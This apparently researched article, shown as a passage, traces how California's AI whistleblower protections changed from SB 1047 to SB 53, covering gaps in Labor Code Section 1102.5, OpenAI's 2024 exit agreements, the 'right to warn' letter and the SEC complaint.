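# How AI Whistleblower Protection Changed from California's SB 1047 to SB 53

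## The gap in existing law and how a California bill is rewritten

In 2024 and 2025, California's legislature passed two bills on advanced artificial intelligence, each with protections for workers who report dangers at the companies that build it. Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to safeguard against mass-casualty or very costly harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, also by Wiener, was a narrower bill in the spring of 2025, covering whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Later amendments added wider duties for large AI developers, and the bill became law on September 29, 2025.

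A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at their workplace. Retaliation is punishment for reporting, such as dismissal or demotion. California had outlawed some retaliation forty years before either bill, and that law already applied to people at AI companies. The value of a new clause therefore depends on what the older law leaves out.

### What Section 1102.5 protects

The older law, the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), protects employees. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a model workplace notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, calls employees "the protected class of individuals" and defines them as people whom a private or public employer employs. That definition does not clearly include independent contractors or outside safety testers, though the section does apply to some businesses that use workers supplied by another firm.

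An employee may report a suspected breach of law, which means a violation of a state or federal statute or a failure to comply with a local, state or federal rule. The employee can be mistaken, as long as they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a case in which an employee had misunderstood a law on pay disparity. The trial judge threw out the jury's verdict for the employee because of this mistake, but the appeal court reversed the judge because the section required only a reasonable belief.

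The report must also go to a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. Testimony to a public body holding an inquiry also counts, but reports to journalists do not.

That list grew slowly. Justice Liu traced its history for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023). In 1984 the legislature protected only reports to agencies. In 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, it added protection for workers who refuse to take part in illegal activity and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. It did not protect reports made inside the company until 2013. In *Kolla's*, a bartender at an Orange County nightclub complained to the owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration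 authorities. The lower court thought she had not "disclosed" anything because the owner already knew. The Supreme Court disagreed. Its reading also matters for engineers, who will often report problems to managers who already know about them.

An employer may not punish an employee for making a qualifying report, or because it suspects one is coming. It also may not adopt or enforce a rule or policy that prevents such reports, or punish a worker for whistleblowing in an earlier job or for being related to a whistleblower. An employer that breaks these rules can owe the employee up to $10,000 per violation and may have to pay the employee's lawyers. The Labor Commissioner's Office adds reinstatement and lost wages to these remedies. The employer can still win if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

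A neighboring provision, Section 1102.7, requires the state's Attorney General to run a whistleblower hotline. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a California Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, summarizes the rules. Callers may report possible violations of statutes and regulations, or a company's breach of its fiduciary duties to shareholders, investors or employees. The Attorney General must refer each call to the appropriate authority, and the state must keep the names of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review. The hotline, too, covers breaches of duty but not danger as such.

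### Dangerous but lawful

Suppose an engineer at an AI company tests a model before release and finds that it gives an untrained person usable help making a chemical weapon. Her managers read the results and decide to release the model anyway. No statute or regulation requires the test or forbids the release. She writes to the Attorney General, and the company fires her.

Under Section 1102.5, she would have to show reasonable cause to believe that her information disclosed a violation, and she has no violation to point to. Liu wrote that the section does not protect an employee who merely objects to an employer's policies or "discretionary decisions". A decision to release a product that no law restricts looks very much like a discretionary decision. The tolerance for honest mistakes does not help her either, because it covers an employee who is wrong about what the law forbids, and this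 engineer knows that no law applies. If she had refused to work on the release, she would have met the same obstacle, because the section protects a refusal only where the activity would break the law.

The Labor Commissioner's notice mentions safety, but only unsafe conditions or practices in the employee's own employment or workplace. That language covers a laboratory technician exposed to fumes at work, but not an engineer worried about harm to people outside the workplace.

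If the company had told investors or customers that the model was safe, a good lawyer might be able to argue that the engineer was protected because she suspected fraud. But her protection would then depend on what the company had said publicly, not on how great the danger was.

The three organizations that sponsored SB 53 (Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) described the problem to legislators in a coalition letter, which the Senate Judiciary Committee reprinted. They argued that in more established industries a safety hazard is likely to violate some existing law, so a worker who reports it is already protected. They called AI "a nearly unregulated industry", where dangerous behavior might not be illegal. The sponsors were advocates for the bill, but the gap they described follows from the wording of Section 1102.5. It is much less clear how often the gap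 had hurt anyone. The committee's analysis names no AI worker who had lost a retaliation claim because of it.

The old limit also has some merit. In the nightclub case, the lawyer the court appointed to argue the other side warned that a broad reading would turn everyday workplace disputes into whistleblower cases. Liu answered that the employee must still have reason to suspect a breach of law. A clause that protects reports of lawful danger lacks that safeguard, so it needs to define how much harm counts as danger, how likely the harm must be, and how it would come about. Both of Wiener's bills had to set that threshold. A high one may leave the engineer unprotected, while a low one will make employers worry that any quarrel over a release date can become a lawsuit.

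### Silence by contract

Companies can keep workers quiet through contracts as well as retaliation. A nondisclosure agreement forbids a worker from revealing company information, and a nondisparagement agreement forbids a worker from criticizing the company. The coalition claimed in its letter that AI companies' agreements were often so broad that they limited "nearly all disclosures that are not explicitly protected by law".

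Such a contract takes effect before a worker reports anything. A worker who expects to be sued or to forfeit money for reporting may say nothing, and a ban on retaliation is then of little use because the company has not retaliated.

Section 1102.5 offers a partial remedy, since employers may not enforce a rule or policy that prevents protected reports. But like the rest of the section, the remedy covers only reports of suspected violations of law, so it would not help the engineer with the chemical-weapon results challenge her nondisclosure agreement. The California Labor Code also exempts an employer's rules that protect trade secrets, and its actions against employees who break them. An AI company would likely call its test results and training methods trade secrets, so it might contest even a report of a real violation.

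The passage the committee printed from the letter cites no particular contract. The best-known example was OpenAI's exit agreements, which were publicly disputed in 2024.

### How the text changes

A California bill must pass the 40-member Senate and the 80-member Assembly, and legislators can rewrite it at almost every step. They amended SB 1047 ten times between its introduction and its final vote, and SB 53 seven times, so a claim like "SB 53 protects contractors" is unclear without the date of the version it refers to.

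Wiener introduced both bills in the Senate, where each went to the Rules Committee for assignment and then waited about a month before anyone could act on it. While a bill is in committee, its author can change it by submitting *author's amendments*. The histories of the two bills list no committee vote on these amendments. The record shows the new text and its date, but not who asked for the change.

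*Committee amendments* are made when members vote to pass a bill "as amended", and the new text usually appears a few days later. A Senate committee voted on SB 53 on March 25, 2025, and the amended text appeared on March 27. An analysis identifies a bill by the date of its text rather than the date of the vote, so the analysis for the Judiciary Committee's April 8 hearing covers the March 27 version.

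These analyses are the most informative papers in the file. The April 8 analysis sets out existing law, explains the bill provision by provision, reprints its author's argument and the sponsors' letter, and lists sixteen supporting organizations and no opponents. Courts also use committee analyses. Liu consulted ones from 1984, 2003 and 2013 to work out what "disclose" meant. But an analysis records only the positions that people submitted. The committee wrote that it had received "no timely opposition", but a company may still have had doubts that it kept to itself or raised with someone else.

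Bills that cost the state money also go to each house's Appropriations Committee, which puts many of them on a *suspense file* and decides on them together at a later hearing. Both of Wiener's bills went onto the file in both houses. On August 29, 2025, the Assembly Appropriations Committee released SB 53 from its file with amendments and stopped Senate bills 32 and 35. The California State Senate's *Senate Weekly History* (2025) lists each of the stopped bills as "Held in committee and under submission" and gives no reason.

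After the committees, the whole house can still adopt *floor amendments*, which can leave less of a written record. The Assembly amended SB 1047 on the floor on August 22, 2024, and passed it six days later without sending it back to a committee. It amended SB 53 on September 5, 2025, after suspending one of its own rules, but then referred the bill back to the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which approved it on September 11. The suspension is weak evidence of special favor, because the Assembly suspended the same rule for a price-gouging bill that day.

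The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) is the official record of roll-call votes, and the Chief Clerk keeps the amendments on file. Transcripts are also available, but they may contain little detail about amendments. The nonprofit news organization CalMatters published a transcript of an August 2024 Assembly session in which the presiding member dealt with a batch of committee changes by saying only "amendments deemed adopted".

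When the second house changes a bill, the first house must hold a *return vote*, formally called concurrence, on whether to accept the changes. The Senate accepted the Assembly's version of SB 1047 by 30 to 9 and its version of SB 53 by 29 to 8. Senator Scott Wiener's office reported the SB 1047 vote as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. A senator may have added a vote late, but this is a guess.

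The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. The governor must explain a veto in a written message. The legislature can override a veto by a two-thirds vote of both houses, but this rarely happens, as KTVU noted in *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*. An override takes 27 votes in the Senate, according to the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024). SB 1047 had received 30 votes in the Senate, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of two-thirds. Vetoes are fairly common. By CalMatters' count, Newsom vetoed nearly 16 percent of the about 1,200 bills that reached him in 2024.

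None of these stages leaves a record of private bargaining. Comparing two successive versions of the bill shows that a phrase was deleted and roughly when, and a letter may show that a company wanted it deleted. If the letter came before the deletion and asked for that exact change, a reader can reasonably suspect a connection. But a meeting between the author's staff and the governor's could have mattered more, and it would not appear in the bill's history. The best evidence is an analysis, or a statement by the bill's author, that gives the reason for the change.

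The dates below come from the bills' official histories, as reproduced by LegiPlex for SB 1047 and by LegiScan's *CA SB53* for SB 53. The date given for a committee amendment is the date of the new text, except for May 16, 2024, which is the date of the vote.

| Date | Bill | Step |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, 2024 | SB 1047 | Introduction in the Senate |
| March 20, 2024 | SB 1047 | Author's amendments |
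| April 8, 2024 | SB 1047 | Committee amendments (Senate Judiciary) |
| April 16, 2024 | SB 1047 | Author's amendments |
| April 30, 2024 | SB 1047 | Author's amendments |
| May 16, 2024 | SB 1047 | Committee amendments (Senate Appropriations) |
| May 21, 2024 | SB 1047 | Senate passage |
| June 5, 2024 | SB 1047 | Author's amendments |
| June 20, 2024 | SB 1047 | Committee amendments (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection) |
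| July 3, 2024 | SB 1047 | Committee amendments (Assembly Judiciary) |
| August 19, 2024 | SB 1047 | Committee amendments (Assembly Appropriations) |
| August 22, 2024 | SB 1047 | Floor amendments |
| August 28, 2024 | SB 1047 | Assembly passage |
| August 29, 2024 | SB 1047 | Return vote in the Senate |
| September 9, 2024 | SB 1047 | Presentation to the governor |
| September 29, 2024 | SB 1047 | Veto |
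| January 7, 2025 | SB 53 | Introduction in the Senate |
| February 27, 2025 | SB 53 | Author's amendments |
| March 27, 2025 | SB 53 | Committee amendments (Senate Governmental Organization) |
| May 23, 2025 | SB 53 | Committee amendments (Senate Appropriations) |
| May 28, 2025 | SB 53 | Senate passage |
| July 8, 2025 | SB 53 | Author's amendments |
| July 17, 2025 | SB 53 | Committee amendments (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection) |
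| September 2, 2025 | SB 53 | Committee amendments (Assembly Appropriations) |
| September 5, 2025 | SB 53 | Floor amendments |
| September 12, 2025 | SB 53 | Assembly passage |
| September 13, 2025 | SB 53 | Return vote in the Senate |
| September 23, 2025 | SB 53 | Presentation to the governor |
| September 29, 2025 | SB 53 | Signature |

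## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter

In mid-May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist, and the two had led the company's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike soon said he thought OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety, but most former employees said nothing. On May 17, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), published by the news site Vox, reported a reason for their silence. OpenAI's exit paperwork barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned.

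Vox later published three versions of the paperwork, and the agreement that governed the equity is also public, so readers can check much of the reporting against the contracts.

### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI was a private company worth about $80 billion at the time, according to Vox, and its employees often received most of their expected pay as equity, held as units in a holding company. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of a grant normally vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Employees tended to assume that vested units were theirs to keep, like salary already paid.

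The equity agreement had an exception to this. A person who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, which is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events. If they did not sign, the company would cancel all their units, including vested ones, as of the day they left, and they would have to return any payments received on those units since then. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could put much more into it than a promise not to sue.

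The General Release that OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees offered them only the chance to keep their vested units in return for signing. By signing, they gave up their legal claims against the company, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, to the extent the law allows. An employee who had left after retaliation might therefore sign away the right to sue over it.

The nondisparagement term covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party, if the speaker made them in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. It also protected the company's directors, employees and equity holders. It had no end date and no exception for true statements. A separate paragraph required former employees to keep the company's information confidential unless the chief operating officer agreed in writing to its release. That paragraph defined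 confidential information broadly enough to include the company's policies, staffing and "philosophies".

Former employees also had to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". They could discuss the terms with a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant or close family member, but were liable if one of those people told anyone else. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The published version covers only the agreement's "terms and monetary settlement amount", so admitting to having signed might not have been a breach. Few people would have wanted to test this, since a breach allowed OpenAI to recover their equity and its legal fees. The secrecy also made it harder for colleagues who were thinking of leaving to learn what they would have to sign.

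The release contained exceptions, which Vox's articles do not mention. Former employees could still give information to any state or federal agency and take part in its investigations, though they waived any money they might recover by doing so. They could also obey court orders, speak about sexual harassment and exercise rights under federal labor law that a contract cannot remove. They could therefore report a safety concern to a regulator, but they risked losing their equity if they took it to a newspaper.

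OpenAI's equity agreement gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but the release itself lapsed after seven days. Vox quoted emails in which OpenAI representatives resisted requests for more time, and one warned an employee that not signing "could impact your equity". Another former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents stating that people who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers.

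A tender offer is a sale organized by the company that lets holders turn their units into cash. A private company's equity has no public market, so someone shut out of these sales may own units worth millions of dollars and be unable to sell them. OpenAI's threat to shut people out had a firm basis in the equity agreement, which let the company choose who could take part and forbade other transfers without its consent. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

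Even members who signed could lose their equity. The company could force a member out and cancel their units if it decided in good faith that their continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. OpenAI might have argued that this applied to a prominent critic.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit because he doubted OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign the exit agreement. He said publicly that he had given up what would probably have become a huge sum of money. OpenAI has said it never canceled anyone's vested equity. The two accounts are consistent, because the paperwork gave Kokotajlo good reason to think his equity was gone, even if the company never canceled it.

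### What OpenAI took back

After Piper's article appeared, OpenAI first responded that it had never canceled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On May 18, Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity. He apologized and wrote that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

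Four days later, Vox reported that Altman had signed the equity agreement of April 10, 2023, and that Kwon had signed the exit letter. The signatures prove that they approved the documents, but not that they read every clause. Altman could more easily have missed the cancellation clause, which is about fifty pages into a dense legal agreement. Kwon is less likely to have missed the requirement, because he signed the exit letter as general counsel, and the letter states in one plain sentence that the employee must sign a release to keep vested units.

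In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on a court declaration by former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Markov, who by then worked for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about his knowledge of and involvement in the company's practices.

In a memo dated May 23, 2024 and seen by CNBC, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also said it would not enforce nondisparagement terms or nonsolicitation terms, which restrict approaches to a former employer's staff or business contacts. OpenAI told CNBC that it would remove nondisparagement terms from its standard exit paperwork. It made an exception for existing agreements in which the company and the employee had both promised not to disparage each other.

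CNBC's account of the memo does not mention any release from the duty of confidentiality. If that duty remained, a former employee could now call OpenAI reckless but could not safely publish the test result that had led her to think so.

OpenAI was also vague about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. This statement was weaker than a promise never to exclude someone for refusing to sign or for criticizing the company. OpenAI's promises also did not bind any other AI company.

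### The letter of June 4

Twelve days after the memo, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked every advanced AI company to make commitments of this kind. Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, a count Time also reported, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind.

Seven people signed the letter by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda from Google DeepMind. Nanda was the only named signatory working at one of the companies at the time. Six others signed anonymously, including four current OpenAI employees. This fits the signatories' claim that some of them feared retaliation, although the anonymous signers may also have had other reasons. Three prominent AI scientists,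 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know much about the dangers of their systems that the public does not, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they wrote, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements prevented employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. The signatories thought ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these "focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

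That accurately describes California's Section 1102.5. The claim that contracts let employees talk only to their employer is too broad as a description of the published OpenAI release, which allowed them to give information to government agencies. But the signatories came from several companies and may have had other contracts in mind.

They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
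2. It will help set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let these people raise such concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

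Under the fourth principle, employees would be free to go to the public directly until their company had an adequate anonymous process. The signatories accepted that employees should use such a process first once it existed, so a company could limit public disclosure by creating one.

The signatories addressed companies rather than legislators, and they did not mention SB 1047, which was then before California's Assembly. The letter shows what these insiders wanted in June 2024, but on its own it is not evidence that they caused any change to the bill.

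### The complaint to the SEC

In June, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, arguing that the company's contracts already broke federal law. On July 1 their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler to ask for an investigation. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, obtained the letter, and his office gave it to the press. The Washington Post first reported the story on July 13 in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

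The SEC has a rule against impeding people who want to tell the agency about possible securities violations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explained. The whistleblowers' law firm listed four alleged violations in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
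- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep agreements confidential even when the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to waive the financial rewards that Congress created to encourage whistleblowing.

The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a nondisclosure agreement and to fine the company for each improper agreement. They also wanted the SEC to require OpenAI to tell past and current employees about the violations and about their right to report to the agency. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) called the agreements "clear violations" of the Dodd-Frank Act, the federal law behind the SEC's whistleblower program, and possible violations of laws against obstructing justice.

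The firm described the four violations as documented, but the published exit release supports some better than others. The allegation about rewards has the most support, since an employee who signed gave up the right to money for taking part in an agency's investigation. The wording still leaves some doubt, because one paragraph refers only to recovery "from OpenAI", and the SEC pays whistleblower awards.

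The allegation about consent is weaker. The confidentiality paragraph requires written permission with no exception for federal authorities, but under an earlier paragraph, nothing in the agreement prevents an employee from giving information to a federal agency. That provision also weakens much of the allegation about nondisparagement. A careful lawyer would probably conclude that the employee could speak to the SEC, but a worried employee with seven days to decide might not. The whistleblowers also complained about employment agreements and other contracts, which may have been worse. Their formal complaint remained confidential.

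OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told The Washington Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make "protected disclosures". She added that OpenAI had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. Her statement did not address the allegations about consent or rewards. It also offered little to someone who wanted to report a danger that broke no law, because a disclosure is "protected" only if a law or policy covers it.

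Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. On August 1, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had agreed. The answers could have shown how the consent requirement worked in practice.

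Even a complete victory at the SEC would have done nothing for reports of danger that involved no securities violation.

### Which demands a state law could meet

The June letter called for voluntary promises. Most of them could also become legal duties, although some are much easier to write into a statute than the rest.

The simplest option is a ban on silencing contracts. A state can forbid employers to make or enforce agreements that stop workers from reporting danger, and declare such terms void. California already has a similar rule in Section 1102.5, which it could extend. A legislature could also protect public criticism, as the letter's first principle requires.

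The part about equity needs more careful drafting. OpenAI threatened people who were leaving or had already left. These people had no reason to fear dismissal or demotion, so a useful law would have to cover former employees and treat cancelling their equity, or barring them from selling it, as retaliation. Jurisdiction is also a difficulty, because California law governed OpenAI's exit release but the equity agreement belonged to a Delaware company. California could probably penalize an employer for making the threat more easily than it could rewrite the equity agreement.

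A state can also require an anonymous channel. It could order companies to pass anonymous reports to their boards, and it could take reports itself through the Attorney General's existing hotline. The signatories' third recipient, an independent organization with relevant expertise, would be harder to provide because the legislature would have to choose or create one. "Verifiably anonymous" suggests that employees should be able to check that nobody can trace them, which takes good technical design as well as a legal promise. Even then, a report about a test result that only five people have seen may reveal who sent it.

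All four principles cover "risk-related" concerns, so they protect employees who report dangerous conduct even when it is legal. A state can ban retaliation for reporting such concerns, but its statute would need a defined threshold of harm. The phrase "risk-related" is too vague for that, though a company can use it in a promise. The signatories' own examples of risk range from worsening inequality and misinformation to human extinction. The legislature would also have to decide how to treat trade secrets, which the third principle requires employees to protect. It could let workers disclose them to a regulator but not to the public. A law can punish a company for retaliating against critics, but it cannot create a culture of open criticism.

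Public disclosure is the most difficult to protect. Section 1102.5 does not cover reports to journalists, so a state would be creating a new kind of protection. It could protect employees who report first to the company, then to a regulator, and to the public only if neither acts within a fixed time. Someone would still have to judge whether the earlier steps had failed. Companies could also reasonably object that a published account of how an AI model helps people make a chemical weapon could help someone make one. A state could protect the person who published it from being fired, but it could not stop the company from suing under federal trade secret law.

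## SB 1047's whistleblower clause, draft by draft

Legislators wrote SB 1047's whistleblower clause before Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements and before the "right to warn" letter appeared in June 2024. They widened the clause about a month after the letter, and those events may explain some of what they added.

The clause, Section 22607, depended on Section 22603, which listed AI developers' safety duties. A developer had to be able to shut its model down, write and follow a safety protocol, test for dangerous abilities, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from an AI model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person; and other threats of similar severity.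 The duties applied only to "covered models", which in the spring of 2024 meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or models likely to perform as well as those.

### The clause before the dispute

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, from the bill introduced on February 7 to the enrolled text of September 3, the final copy for the governor. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on April 16, contains the whole whistleblower clause. Vox published its first article on the exit agreements a month later.

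The whistleblower clause was in the bill by April 8 at the latest, because on April 16 the drafters edited a sentence already in it. The sentence, about remedies, had covered violations of "this section", and they narrowed it to two of the clause's subdivisions. The lettering supports this dating. Where the drafters added or removed paragraphs elsewhere in the bill that day, they had to reletter the ones that followed, but they relettered nothing in Section 22607.

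The clause may predate the April 16 version of the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis of the March 20 version, opens with a short digest that does not mention whistleblowers. This is weak evidence that the March 20 version lacked the clause, because the official digest of the April 16 version does not mention them either.

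In April, the clause barred a developer from preventing an employee from giving information to the Attorney General, or retaliating against an employee for doing so. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe the developer was violating Section 22603. For ordinary employees, the clause nearly restated Section 1102.5, because SB 1047 would have made the safety duties part of state law.

Other parts of the April clause went further than Section 1102.5. They protected some people who were not ordinary employees and required each developer to set up an internal process for anonymous reports. The developer would have to update the person reporting at least once a month, and share the reports and its responses at least once a quarter with officers and directors who had no conflict of interest. The Attorney General could publish a complaint, or a summary of it, if this served the public interest.

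The June letter called for a similar anonymous channel to company boards in its second principle. The bill's provision came first, so the letter cannot have been its source.

### The changes from June to August

Wiener's bill went through three more drafts by June 5, and the Assembly's privacy committee heard it on June 18. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), which staff wrote for the hearing, describes a clause that matches the April version on the main points. Workers could report to the Attorney General, but only about a developer's failure to comply with the bill. The committee's amendments, which appeared in the June 20 version, did not change this.

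The amendments still affected whistleblowers, because they changed the duties in Section 22603. In earlier drafts, a developer could exempt a model from most duties by certifying that it had no hazardous capabilities. The committee removed this exemption, so workers would have more duties to hold a company to. The bill had also required developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, which staff thought might only mean that a company had to try its best. The committee replaced this with a plain prohibition.

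A later change made some violations harder to identify. The June version required a developer's protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version required the developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing one. A worker who objected during training would therefore need grounds to think the company had been careless. After release, the worker could instead rely on the bill's prohibition on releasing a model with such a risk.

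Near the end of their June analysis, staff wrote that Wiener had agreed to keep working on several matters, including "expanding whistleblower protections" with the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which was due to hear the bill next. They gave no reason for the expansion.

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported on August 12 that the bill's whistleblower protections had grown after a recommendation by the privacy committee. Workers could now go to the Labor Commissioner as well as the Attorney General, and they could report a model capable of causing critical harm. These two additions, the most important in the clause's history, almost certainly arrived in the July 3 version, which contained the Assembly Judiciary Committee's amendments. It was the only new version between June 20 and the article's publication.

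Legislators amended the bill twice more, on August 19 and August 22. The official digest of the August 22 version, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), describes the clause in the same words as the digest of the enrolled bill. The table compares the April 16 version with the final, enrolled version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

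| Element | April 16 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisors who work on hazardous capabilities | The same groups, plus subcontractors |
| Who must obey | Developers | Developers of covered models, and their contractors and subcontractors |
| What workers may report to the state | Breaches of Section 22603 | Breaches of Section 22603, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm even where no law is broken |
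| To whom | Attorney General | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner |
| Contracts | No specific rule | No use of employment terms to prevent a report |
| Internal process | Anonymous, with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors | The same, with more grounds for reporting, access for contractors' employees and records kept for seven years |
| Publication of complaints | By the Attorney General | By the Attorney General or Labor Commissioner, after redaction |
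| Remedies for workers | Relief under two Labor Code sections on court orders | Temporary or preliminary court orders under the same sections |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, then up to 30 percent | Usually the Labor Code penalty of up to $10,000 |

### Danger without a violation

The final clause addressed the gap in Section 1102.5 by letting a worker report that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law".

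The engineer with the chemical-weapon results hardly needs the new wording if her company's model is a covered model. Section 22603 forbids the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and she can report a violation of that section, as she could have under the April clause. The new wording matters most if the model is too small to be covered.

In 2024 that meant every known model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the computing power the bill's definition required. The final clause extended to reports about smaller models, but it bound only developers of covered models and their contractors. A company that had never trained a covered model could still fire the engineer, but once it trained one, the clause would protect reports about all its models.

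The harm the engineer warned of would also have to meet the definition of critical harm. The final version excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so her employer might argue that the chemistry was in textbooks. She would not have to disprove this, because she would need only reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk.

The company could also have argued from the definition of critical harm, which the final bill limited to harm "caused or materially enabled by a covered model" or a model derived from one. Read literally, that definition meant a smaller model could not cause critical harm, so the extension to smaller models would have had no effect. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless, so the engineer would probably have won, though she might have needed a lawsuit to settle the question.

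Readers at the time could easily miss the clause's full scope because the digest at the front of the final bill mentions only risks from "the covered model". *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections* (Broad-Cavanagh, 2024), written for a whistleblower law firm, quoted the narrower wording. It also suggested that workers would need to determine whether the conduct they were reporting was illegal, which the final clause did not require.

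### Contractors, advisors and officers

AI companies rely on outsiders, including some unpaid academics, to test their models. Section 1102.5 does not clearly protect these testers. SB 1047's whistleblower clause covered them from at least mid-April by counting them as employees.

The clause covered employees in any job, but it covered contractors and unpaid advisors only if they were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing" hazardous capabilities. The final version replaced "hazardous capabilities" with the risk of critical harm. An outside chemist who tested a model for weapons knowledge would qualify, but a contractor who repaired the company's air conditioning would not, even if he overheard something alarming.

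Of the people the clause covered, employees of outside firms probably gained the most from the summer's changes. Suppose the chemist works for a small testing company with a contract from an AI developer. The April version barred the developer from retaliating against her, but it did not bind her own employer, which might fire her to keep the contract. The final version applied the same bans to contractors and subcontractors. It also let their employees use the developer's anonymous process and required the developer to tell its own employees about this right.

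Both versions of the clause included corporate officers. Senior executives often have the fullest view of a company's risks, and they may have the most money to lose. The clause did not name board members, who would have received the quarterly reports but had no clear protection if they gave one to the state.

The clause did not name former employees either. The Markup wrote that the bill would protect "employees like Kokotajlo", but he had already left OpenAI, so he would have had to persuade a court that the word "employee" included him.

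### What the clause did about contracts

The April version banned developers from preventing reports to the Attorney General but did not mention how they might do so. The final version specified that developers could not prevent reports "through terms and conditions of employment" or by seeking to enforce such terms. This rule would clearly cover a nondisclosure agreement in an employment contract.

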